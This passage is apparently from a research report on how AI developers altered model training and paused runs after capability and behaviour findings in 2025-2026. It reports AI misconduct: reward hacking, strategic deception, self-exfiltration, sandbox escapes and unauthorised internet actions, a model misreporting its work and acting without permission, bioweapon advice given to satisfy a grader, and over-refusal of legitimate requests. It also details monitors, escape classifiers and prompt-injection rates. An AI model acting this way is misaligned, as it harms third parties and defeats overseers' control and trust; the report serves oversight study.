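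The announcement also leaves out how Anthropic tried to reduce the capability, at what stage of training, and how much this weakened the model in other areas. The company could have filtered security texts from the pretraining data, used unlearning, or rewarded the model for failing at certain tasks. It might only have left out some practice material, which would also count as an effort to reduce the capability.

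Users had been complaining for weeks that the older model, Opus 4.6, had become worse, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Some suspected Anthropic of scaling it back to save money or to free computing power for Mythos. These suspicions were about money and computing power, so they are not evidence that Anthropic reduced the model's cyber skill for safety reasons.

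### Whether Opus 4.7 became worse at hacking

Opus 4.7 scored 73.1 percent on CyberGym, six points above the 67 percent that Anthropic had reported for Opus 4.6 earlier in April. But Anthropic's launch chart for Opus 4.7 revised the older model's score to 73.8 percent. The revised score is probably the better one to use because Anthropic published it for a direct comparison. By that measure, Opus 4.7 scored 0.7 points lower, a difference of about 11 of the 1,507 tasks, which could easily be chance.

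Opus 4.7 did clearly better than Opus 4.6 on the Firefox test. It made at least partial progress in 35.2 percent of attempts, while Opus 4.6 apparently did so in 15.2 percent. These figures come from different runs, but a change in the test is unlikely to explain the gap, since Mythos Preview's score rose only from 84 to 86.8 percent between the same two reports. Opus 4.7 still rarely produced a full exploit, succeeding in 1.2 percent of attempts.

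In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the system card and judged Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 similar in cybersecurity. The results show no clear overall decline, but they do not show that Anthropic's efforts failed. Opus 4.7 was notably better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, and cyber skill tends to rise with programming skill, so its CyberGym score might have risen without those efforts.

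But the flat score is weak evidence of a deliberate reduction. In the same launch chart, Opus 4.7 lost 4.4 points on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, and Anthropic did not say it had tried to reduce that ability. New models sometimes do worse on a test for unrelated reasons. Measuring the effect properly would require comparing Opus 4.7 with a version trained the same way but without the reduction, and Anthropic has not published such a comparison.

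Deployment safeguards had a far larger measured effect. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7's CyberGym score dropped from 73.1 to 7.1 percent with its classifiers switched on, and that the model made no progress on the Firefox test. Anthropic did not rely on training alone to keep the public from using the model's cyber skills.

### Leaving cyber tasks out

For later models, Anthropic described a simpler measure. It said that it had not trained them on cybersecurity tasks.

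| Model | Date in 2026 | What Anthropic said about cyber training |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | It experimented with efforts to reduce cyber capabilities differentially |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | It intentionally avoided cyber tasks (stated in July) |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 June | It did not deliberately train the model on cyber tasks |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | It intentionally avoided cyber tasks |

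Leaving cyber tasks out of training is different from actively reducing a model's hacking skill. Suppose a developer has 100,000 practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and in 3,000 of them the model has to break into a program. If the developer leaves those out, the model still practises on the other 97,000. It learns to read unfamiliar code, trace the cause of a crash and keep working through a long problem, all of which are useful to an attacker. To actively reduce the model's hacking skill, the developer would also have to suppress what it had learned about hacking from the remaining tasks.

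The training and cybersecurity sections of Opus 4.8's system card do not mention that Anthropic left cyber tasks out of the model's training. Anthropic disclosed this two months later in *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, which says that the company had "intentionally avoided" training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, as with Opus 4.8. For Sonnet 5, a smaller and cheaper model, Anthropic wrote only that it "did not deliberately train" the model on such tasks. This is a weaker statement, since it could mean either that Anthropic decided to leave the tasks out or that it never planned to include them.

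It is also unclear what Anthropic counts as a cyber task. Learning to fix memory errors teaches a model some of what it would need to exploit them, and Anthropic could reasonably classify such programming exercises as ordinary software engineering. The statements concern tasks, so they do not rule out books, articles and code about security in the pretraining data. Opus 5 also learned from synthetic data generated by other models, and Anthropic did not say which models or what the data covered.

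Anthropic also did not say in these statements whether it had trained earlier models, such as Opus 4.6, on cyber tasks. Leaving them out may therefore have been a change in training or an existing practice that the company had only now announced. The words "intentionally avoided" suggest that Anthropic would otherwise have included such tasks, but they do not establish that it had done so before.

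### How much Opus 5 improved anyway

Opus 5 was much better at hacking than Opus 4.8, even though Anthropic had avoided cyber tasks when training both. The table compares them with Mythos 5, the more capable successor to Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. Anthropic ran all these tests with its deployment safeguards off.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
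|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, number of full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Firefox 147, share of attempts with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| OSS-Fuzz, share of targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | About 80% |
| CyScenarioBench, average solve rate | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The tests measure different parts of an attack:

- **ExploitBench** gives the model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and counts how often it builds an exploit that can run any code the attacker chooses.
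- **Firefox 147** gives the model a collection of crashes and asks it to pick a usable one and turn it into an exploit that copies a secret file.
- **OSS-Fuzz** asks the model to find a flaw in open-source software without any hint about where it is, and then to take the attack as far as it can.
- **CyScenarioBench** tests whether the model can plan and carry out an attack with many stages on a simulated network that has some defensive monitoring. The version in the table has nine challenges.

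The number of full exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99 with Opus 5, which also found flaws almost as well as Mythos 5 on OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic attributed these gains to general improvements in capability. This explanation is well supported, because Opus 5 more than doubled Opus 4.8's score on Frontier-Bench, a software engineering test, and software engineering skills overlap heavily with those used to find and exploit flaws.

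Memory could account for some of the improvement. Opus 5's knowledge extends to May 2026, and Mozilla had fixed the Firefox flaws before Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card in early April. The V8 flaws in ExploitBench are also known and patched. Opus 5 may therefore have read about some of these flaws in pretraining, as OpenAI suspected Astra had. This is less likely with CyScenarioBench, because Irregular wrote its scenarios from scratch and keeps them private. Opus 5 improved there too, but by only 9.3 points. General ability seems to explain a good part of the rise, but the largest jumps in the table may overstate its effect.

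#### The mixed results of Sonnet 5

Cyber skill does not always rise with general ability. Sonnet 5 scored 52.7 percent on CyberGym, down from 65.2 percent for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, although it was stronger in most other respects. This is the clearest decline in a cyber score among the models that Anthropic said it trained without cyber tasks.

Anthropic reported improvements on the other three cyber tests. Sonnet 5 made at least partial progress in 13.2 percent of Firefox attempts, compared with 8.8 percent for Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 also got further on ExploitBench and found flaws in more of the OSS-Fuzz targets. If leaving cyber tasks out of training had an effect, it would probably have appeared on more than one test.

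Refusals could also explain the lower CyberGym score. Sonnet 5 declined malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, and it also refused legitimate ones more often. Switching off the classifiers would not remove refusals the model learned in training. Anthropic did not say whether refusals affected the score.

The OSS-Fuzz results are hard to compare because Anthropic's system cards contradict each other and some of the scores came from an older test set-up. The Sonnet 5 card gives 38.5 percent as the share of targets on which Opus 4.8 failed, but the Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 cards give it as the share on which Opus 4.8 succeeded. The Sonnet 5 card is probably wrong. If so, Sonnet 5 found flaws in 54.5 percent of targets and Opus 4.8 in 38.5 percent, though Anthropic described Sonnet 5 as slightly less capable on this test.

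### The UK institute's tests of Opus 5

AISI independently tested early checkpoints of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges, and Anthropic included the findings in the system card. AISI judged that Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview were similarly capable of attacking small business networks with weak security once they had access.

Opus 5 completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts on The Last Ones, a range that simulates an attack on a business network. Both Mythos models had comparable results. A similar range, Doing Life, adds basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine. No model had completed it. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than the Mythos models, but completed fewer steps on average than they did.

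The third range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. Only Mythos Preview had completed it, in three of ten attempts. Opus 5 got further on average than Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is newer and generally stronger than Mythos Preview but did worse on this range, so results on a single range are evidently a rough guide to skill.

These findings are compatible with Opus 5's weaker exploit writing because the tests require different skills. AISI's ranges contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker can get through many such weaknesses by combining known techniques in the right order, without writing a difficult new browser exploit. Leaving out cyber tasks may therefore have done least to prevent attacks that work against poorly defended organisations.

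CyScenarioBench complicates this explanation, because it also tests long attacks on networks and Opus 5 was well behind Mythos 5 on it. Its simulated defenders respond to the attack, whereas AISI's ranges record suspicious activity but nobody acts on it. Opus 5 may cope less well when it has to adapt. This reading is tentative because CyScenarioBench has only nine challenges and AISI's test has only three ranges.

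AISI noted that its ranges are small and lack much of the protection that real businesses have. It also gave the model a starting point and a goal, but thought a larger computing budget would probably have improved the results. The finding still matters for judging the training decision because it compares the models under the same conditions. By that measure, a model trained without cyber tasks was about as dangerous to a weakly defended network as the models Anthropic had considered too risky for unrestricted release.

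### Why Opus 5 was worse at exploitation

Opus 5 found flaws nearly as well as Mythos 5 but was much less able to exploit them. On the Firefox test, Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 218 attempts and turned 131 of those (60 percent) into full exploits. Mythos 5 made progress in 225 attempts and turned 221 (98 percent) into full exploits. On OSS-Fuzz, Opus 5 took full control of a program's execution on four targets, and Mythos 5 did so on 13.

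The omission could explain this pattern. Ordinary programming gives a model plenty of practice in finding bugs but little reason to turn them into attacks, so a model that had never practised exploitation would plausibly be good at finding bugs but weaker at exploiting them. The weakness also looks fairly specific to exploitation, because Opus 5 was about as good as Mythos 5 at much other technical work. It was ahead on three of Anthropic's six tests of AI research and engineering, including the harder task of speeding up the training of a language model, where it achieved a 14-fold improvement and Mythos 5 an eightfold one.

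But Mythos 5 was also stronger at long, autonomous biology research, and Anthropic did not say it had kept biology tasks out of Opus 5's training. Mythos 5 may simply be better at very hard problems that take a long time. ExploitGym, a test in which models exploit known flaws in a wider range of software, supports this view. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi observed that Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 with a two-hour limit but fell behind when both had six hours. Mythos 5's growing advantage suggests better persistence or planning, although more practice in exploitation might also help a model make better use of the extra hours.

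OpenAI found that extra training on hacking challenges barely improved gpt-oss, which is another reason to doubt that the omission had a large effect. But gpt-oss usually failed because it handled long tasks badly. Opus 5 is much better at those, so specialised practice might help it more.

The comparison with Mythos 5 cannot show whether leaving cyber tasks out of training made Opus 5 less capable at them. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic did not say whether it had trained Mythos 5 on cyber tasks. If it had not, their omission cannot explain the gap between the two models. The Firefox result is also limited evidence, because Mythos Preview's scores showed that success may depend heavily on a few particular bugs, and Anthropic did not report the harder version of the test for Opus 5.

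A controlled experiment would be more informative. Anthropic could give one copy of a pretrained model its normal post-training, give another copy the same post-training with cyber tasks added, and compare the two. This would not require a second pretraining run, but Anthropic would have to create a model that is better at hacking just for the comparison.

### Whether Mythos Preview caused the change

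The order of events is consistent with a response to the Mythos Preview findings. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 seven weeks after it began using Mythos Preview internally, which was long enough to change post-training but probably too short to build a filter and pretrain a new model. There is less doubt about Opus 5, whose training data runs to May 2026, so at least the later stages of its training must have taken place after the findings.

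The change also applied only to the domain the tests covered. It was not standard industry practice, since OpenAI had trained GPT-5.3-Codex to find vulnerabilities. Leaving out cyber tasks could cost Anthropic sales to security firms, which would get a less skilled model even with the classifiers off.

Anthropic did not directly state the cause of these changes. It mentioned Mythos Preview's cyber skills and the reduction in Opus 4.7 in the same sentence, and it described the omission in Opus 5 under the claim that the model "does not advance the frontier in risky, dual-use capabilities". Both passages strongly suggest that concern about cyber misuse was the reason, but they don't establish whether the findings prompted a new policy or strengthened an existing one. Anthropic could also have had a commercial reason to keep its strongest cyber skills for a separate, restricted model.

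Even so, the finding and the change in training match more closely here than in most earlier cases. Anthropic described a specific result, restricted a model in response, and within days said it had intervened in another model's training to target the same capability. The evidence that Anthropic tried to change training is much stronger than the evidence that the change worked.

Anthropic did not consider leaving cyber tasks out of training sufficient. Because Opus 5 approached Mythos 5 on some tests, Anthropic gave it cyber safeguards similar to Fable 5's, which were stricter than Opus 4.8's. The main exception was that all users could search source code for flaws, which programmers need to do to make their own software safer. Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85 percent less often than Fable 5's, but they still block attempts to write exploits.

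It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic continued to train models without cyber tasks after July. It released Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in September. A good score on a cyber test would not show whether either model had been trained on cyber tasks, since Opus 5 improved so much without that training.

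## Checkpoints repaired or dropped and training runs paused, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also repaired or discarded checkpoints and paused training, mostly because of how their models behaved. Between them, the two companies cited a model's dangerous capability as a reason for pausing training only once.

### Testing many checkpoints

A developer that tests many checkpoints could release one because it was less dangerous than the others. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested several snapshots with ordinary safety training, several helpful-only snapshots and the release candidate, and generally ran every test on each. Some snapshots did better on CBRN tests and others on cybersecurity or autonomy, so Anthropic had the information it needed to pick a version that was weaker at biology.

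Anthropic's account of the decision doesn't mention choosing a weaker snapshot. Anthropic put all the snapshots' scores into a single report for its chief executive, its board and other overseers. It then based its judgment, as usual, on the release candidate and the trend. Choosing a weaker snapshot would have gained Anthropic little, because the report would still have included the stronger snapshots' scores. The procedure is a sensible precaution, but it uses capability scores to choose safeguards, and Anthropic chooses the snapshot on other grounds.

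### Repairing Opus 4

The most worrying fault in the early snapshots of Opus 4 was that system prompts could completely override the model's usual aversion to harmful requests. System prompts are the instructions that a business or developer gives a model before a conversation begins. When Anthropic's testers told one snapshot to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, it searched a simulated marketplace for weapons-grade nuclear material and recommended a seller. With other prompts, early snapshots gave advice on terrorist attacks against infrastructure and on making fentanyl.

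Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. Restoring the dataset did not fully solve the problem, so Anthropic also had to change its fine-tuning in several other ways. In one test, system prompts told the model to deceive customers, for instance by selling them sham medical products. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the released model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

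The nuclear example is close to what a weapons evaluation covers, but it showed only that the model was willing to help, not that its help would have been useful.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined one of the early snapshots and found more strategic deception than in any model it had studied before. It advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, even inside the company. Apollo also believed that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe through scheming, so it based its advice on the model's behaviour rather than its capability.

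Anthropic attributed most of Apollo's findings to the problem with system prompts, which it had not yet repaired in the snapshot Apollo tested. The repair probably worked. Anthropic's own similar tests suggested that the finished Opus 4 behaved roughly like other released models, but it had no results from Apollo's tests on the finished model to confirm this.

Another fault came from the pretraining data. The corpus contained about 150,000 transcripts from an experiment that Anthropic had helped to publish, but not the instructions that explained their fictional setting. As a result, an early checkpoint sometimes behaved as if it worked for the experiment's invented poultry company. Anthropic removed most of this behaviour by adding training examples that taught the model to answer the kind of prompts that triggered it as Claude 3.7 Sonnet would. It also began to put machine-readable markers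 in the transcripts it publishes, so that developers can exclude them from future corpora. The test result changed the model's later training, but it had nothing to do with weapons or hacking.

Anthropic released Opus 4 with at least one known fault. If the model believed it had already begun copying itself out of Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue. Anthropic began training against this only very late, and the behaviour was still largely present in the finished model. The company accepted the risk because it trusted its security and the model rarely started such an attempt.

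### Three discarded days of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company returned Claude Mythos Preview to an earlier checkpoint, discarding three days of reinforcement learning, after it saw signs of reward hacking (earning rewards without doing the assigned task).

The model had started to leave notes for "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits, then changed the training environments so that it would not learn them again. A training environment is a task together with the tools the model may use and the rules for scoring it.

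Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at attacking software, but did not report going back to a less skilled checkpoint for that reason. All the repairs to Opus 4 and Mythos Preview described here were responses to the models' behaviour rather than to capability scores.

By the spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated those only after repairs. Freezing changes to environments does not necessarily stop training, and Anthropic did not say how much training continued.

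Mythos's capability did affect training indirectly that month. Anthropic judged the model capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, which was one of its reasons for a company-wide security effort. Some researchers moved from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, which may have slowed the work they left.

### The pauses of summer 2026

Both companies stopped some training in the summer, and OpenAI did so again in September.

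| Developer | What it stopped | For how long | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Incident during testing, and possible Critical cyber capability |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Incidents during testing |
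| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Escape during training |

#### OpenAI in August

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: the July break-in at Hugging Face by agents taking a cyber test, and preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity.

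The break-in probably mattered more to the two-week pause than the evidence about Astra did. OpenAI wrote about the pause as though it had already ended, which would mean it began by 4 August, three days before OpenAI determined that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI may have seen worrying results before then. But immediately after the break-in, and without mentioning Astra, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access.

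The finding had a clearer effect on Astra's own training. OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to Astra and to cyber-related work because the model might be Critical. As of 18 August, many of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI also began monitoring Astra whenever it used tools, even outside training and evaluation.

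The largest run stayed on hold while OpenAI trained and tested models on a smaller scale to gather more evidence that they behaved as intended. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI changed both the safeguards around its models and their training. It more strictly isolated the computers on which models run code and limited their internet access. Classifiers now examine a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

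OpenAI improved the models that assign rewards during training to catch unsafe behaviour in more kinds of task. It also trained its most capable models to be more honest about their actions and gave them more training on behaviour that could harm outside systems. OpenAI did not describe any attempt to make Astra worse at hacking.

#### Anthropic in August

Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was the second of the leading AI companies to reveal a training pause. The pause covered only higher-risk environments. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during tests in an outside evaluator's environment. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

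These were tests of cyber capability, and the models were running without their cyber safeguards. Anthropic attributed the pause to weak operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour, not to a high score. The models tended to interpret evidence to fit the conclusion that the systems were simulated, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

Anthropic paused some training to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It built a classifier that detects when a model is probing or trying to escape its test environment and blocks the action before it runs. It modified the classifier for reinforcement learning so that training would not reward the model for evading it. Most of the training had resumed by 31 August. Some high-risk environments still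 needed a manual review or a better classifier, and it is unconfirmed whether Anthropic has since restored them all.

Anthropic suspected that flawed environments had contributed to the incidents, and tested the idea by training a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on building biological weapons. Neither the original model nor the public Claude models that Anthropic tested in the cyber simulations behaved as badly.

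The experiment is good evidence that rewarding a model for cheating can make it reckless, even about weapons. It cannot show how much such rewards contributed to the July incidents, because the model had far more exposure to environments that reward cheating than a normal model would. Anthropic said that cheating in training was not the only cause.

In September Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It added new tests, including a hacking challenge with no permitted solution, and renewed its efforts to repair or remove environments that encourage bad behaviour.

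### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be isolated reached the internet during training by exploiting a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. OpenAI's new monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

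OpenAI also ran the records of the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This test is weaker evidence than the real alert in September, because OpenAI improved the system after learning what had happened in July.

During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own research environments. OpenAI said the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool used in much popular web software. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, tightened its network and resumed training on 1 October.

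There is little outside confirmation that the repairs were sufficient. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several more vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

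OpenAI also changed how it trains its models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that frontier training should have no live internet access. This limits what a model can do during training. It may also make the model less practised at using the web, though OpenAI did not report this.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model had become worse in two ways, according to passages quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

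These are alignment results, and Jain's quoted explanation does not mention a dangerous capability. OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra was not involved in the September pause.

OpenAI hoped to keep the base model and put it through further reinforcement learning. That would discard the result of one round of post-training but keep what the model learned in pretraining, including anything about hacking or biology. A filter or a new pretraining run would have been far more expensive, and neither would have been an obvious way to fix dishonesty.

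OpenAI had reasons besides safety to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business and said the model would not have been good for users. Business customers would also object to an assistant that misreports its work. In November OpenAI still cited Astra as an example of a model it was holding back until it could meet its safety standards.

### Safety cases for training

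On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and OpenAI wanted to apply them earlier, during training.

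The technical part covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several measures:

- Agents and people check the training data for faulty tasks, and graders penalise attempts to cheat.
- Automated graders cannot see the model's chain of thought.
- Checkpoints from frontier runs attack the sandboxes to find weaknesses.
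- Records of what the agents did go into storage that nobody can later alter.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language report by 卜, describes OpenAI's rules for approving a training run, which are stricter than an ordinary review. A colleague from another team looks for flaws in the argument for the run and writes a dissent, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If staff do not respond to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

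Under these rules, a team could keep training a model that had become much better at finding software flaws, but it would have to argue convincingly that the model was unlikely to misuse the skill, that the sandbox could contain the model and that the monitors would notice an escape attempt. A capability finding would therefore raise the standard of proof but would not by itself end the run.

OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. thezvi thought the guidelines far better than current practice but doubted that following them all would make an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced model. One of his objections was that attempted misconduct should count as an incident even if something prevents it. The people who can veto a run also have a conflict of interest, because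 they work for the company that wants to finish it.

OpenAI moved towards outside scrutiny on 16 November by signing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine training checkpoints, training data and records of interventions to assess, among other claims, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers. It plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

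### The position by December 2026

By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before public release. David Robinson, who had led its work on safety transparency, argued when he left that autumn that OpenAI fixes problems only once they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. The 2026 pauses largely fit that description, since OpenAI strengthened its isolation after one escape and had to strengthen it again after the next. However, the September monitoring and the safety cases are attempts to catch problems earlier.

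OpenAI then proposed that AI companies adopt shared limits on how far their systems can exceed human abilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary published on 1 December, reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold before continuing. They would judge whether a model had reached a threshold partly by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. A capability measurement could therefore halt development even if no model had misbehaved. OpenAI did not specify the first threshold or how a company would pass the check.

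## What Google, Meta, xAI and other developers disclosed, 2025 and 2026

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* notes that Google DeepMind and xAI, like OpenAI and Anthropic, came to say that their most powerful models might help someone make a biological weapon. A company in this position has to stop people from misusing the model through its service and from stealing the weights, and it can do both without changing how it trains the model. Meta, which reached a similar conclusion about a model in 2026, did mention a change to the training data.

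### Meta's filter for Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 to power its Meta AI assistant. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, because Meta could not rule out that it would contribute substantially to a catastrophic attack. Muse Spark scored 49.7 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, well above human experts. Meta also tested a helpful-only version on tasks based on the practical obstacles to an attack. Meta called a score of at least half the available points on a task "possibly enabling", and the model reached that level on 10 of 15 chemical tasks and 8 of 16 biological ones.

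Meta wrote in its launch announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), that the model strongly refused requests about biological and chemical weapons. It credited "pretraining data filtering, safety-focused post-training, and system-level guardrails". Few developers have linked a data filter to weapons so directly, but Meta did not say what or how much the filter removed, or when the company built it.

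The section on chemical and biological mitigations in Meta's safety report covers refusals, resistance to jailbreaks, deterrence of persistent misuse and monitoring of users, but not data filtering. Meta said it was leaving some safeguards out of the report to avoid weakening them, so the omission does not contradict the announcement.

Meta wrote that it had adopted its mitigations "in response to the 'high risk' determination", and it listed refusals, misuse detection and monitoring. The filter, however, must have come before any test of the finished model. Tests of an earlier model could have prompted it, but Meta cited none. Meta presented filtering as one of the protections it builds in "at every stage" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published on the same day as the announcement. The filter therefore looks like a precaution or a routine measure.

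Meta's filter also seems to have left a lot of hazardous knowledge in place. The helpful-only version of Muse Spark scored 88.4 percent on the biology questions in WMDP, about the same as GPT-5.4 and slightly more than Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick (85.9 percent). The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did no better than guessing on a version of those questions that was harder to answer with shortcuts. Muse Spark's score suggests that Meta kept most of the biology related to dangerous material, but the filter may still have had an effect if Meta aimed it at more dangerous material, which WMDP deliberately avoids.

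Meta AI refused 98 percent of the harmful prompts in BioTIER, a biosecurity test from SecureBio. It also refused 86.7 percent of the virology questions that SecureBio had marked for refusal, compared with 47.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.6 percent for GPT-5.4. Meta tested Muse Spark inside its finished product, with the outer safeguards on, and reached the other models through cloud services. The results therefore do not show how much of the refusing Muse Spark learned in training.

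#### The July update

In July Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 and offered it to outside developers through an API. For the first Muse Spark, it had announced only a private API preview for selected users. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) keeps the high-risk rating for biology and chemistry and adds cybersecurity, where Meta could no longer rule out high risk before safeguards. The model's score had risen from 65.4 to 92.9 percent on the Cybench hacking puzzles and from 43.5 to 59 percent on CyberGym. It was still poor at writing exploits, solving 5 of the 869 tasks in ExploitGym within two hours, while OpenAI had reported 216 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

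Meta again described its response as refusals and monitoring. It did not mention removing security material from the training data or leaving out hacking tasks, as Anthropic had done.

Meta had evidently changed some of its post-training, because the new model was much harder to hijack through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an AI agent will read. In a test without safeguards outside the model, these attacks succeeded 11.9 percent of the time against the first Muse Spark and 0.7 percent against the new one. The improvement is weak evidence of a response to the cyber finding, because Meta was about to let developers connect the model to their own tools and needed this protection however good the model was at hacking.

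### The open-weight Muse Glimmer

In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with about 30 billion parameters that people can download and run on a home computer. Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, training the smaller model to imitate the larger one. According to Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Glimmer was not capable enough to count as "Frontier AI" under the company's policy. Meta assessed it anyway "as a matter of prudence" and rated its chemical and biological risk moderate or lower.

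As with gpt-oss, lasting protection depends mainly on training. The card, which Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* reproduces, lists three protections Meta added during training: examples of safe behaviour, reinforcement learning that penalises policy violations, and synthetic data that teaches the model to handle private information carefully. It does not list a filter for weapons data or describe malicious fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI had tried.

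If Meta filtered Muse Spark's data, Glimmer may have learned less about hazardous topics from it, but any effect on WMDP is again hard to see. Glimmer scored 86.5 percent on the biology questions, only about two points below Muse Spark. It was further behind on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests practical troubleshooting, where it scored 37 percent. The difference in size could explain that gap, since other models of about Glimmer's size scored 33.7 and 43.5 percent.

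Meta argued that Glimmer was unlikely to create new threats because larger open-weight models were already more capable. OpenAI had made a similar argument for gpt-oss. Meta did not report that the tests led it to change Glimmer's training.

### Google's early warnings

Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" for its Gemini models and runs tests to detect when a model is getting close to one (Google DeepMind, 2025). Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the areas the company covers.

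Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, ConductAtlas' summary of a later Google document. ConductAtlas tracks changes to companies' terms and policies. Google responded by running more cyber tests on the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model also reached the threshold, ConductAtlas reports, and Google kept mitigations active for cyber and CBRN risks. It is unclear from the summary whether any of those mitigations involved training.

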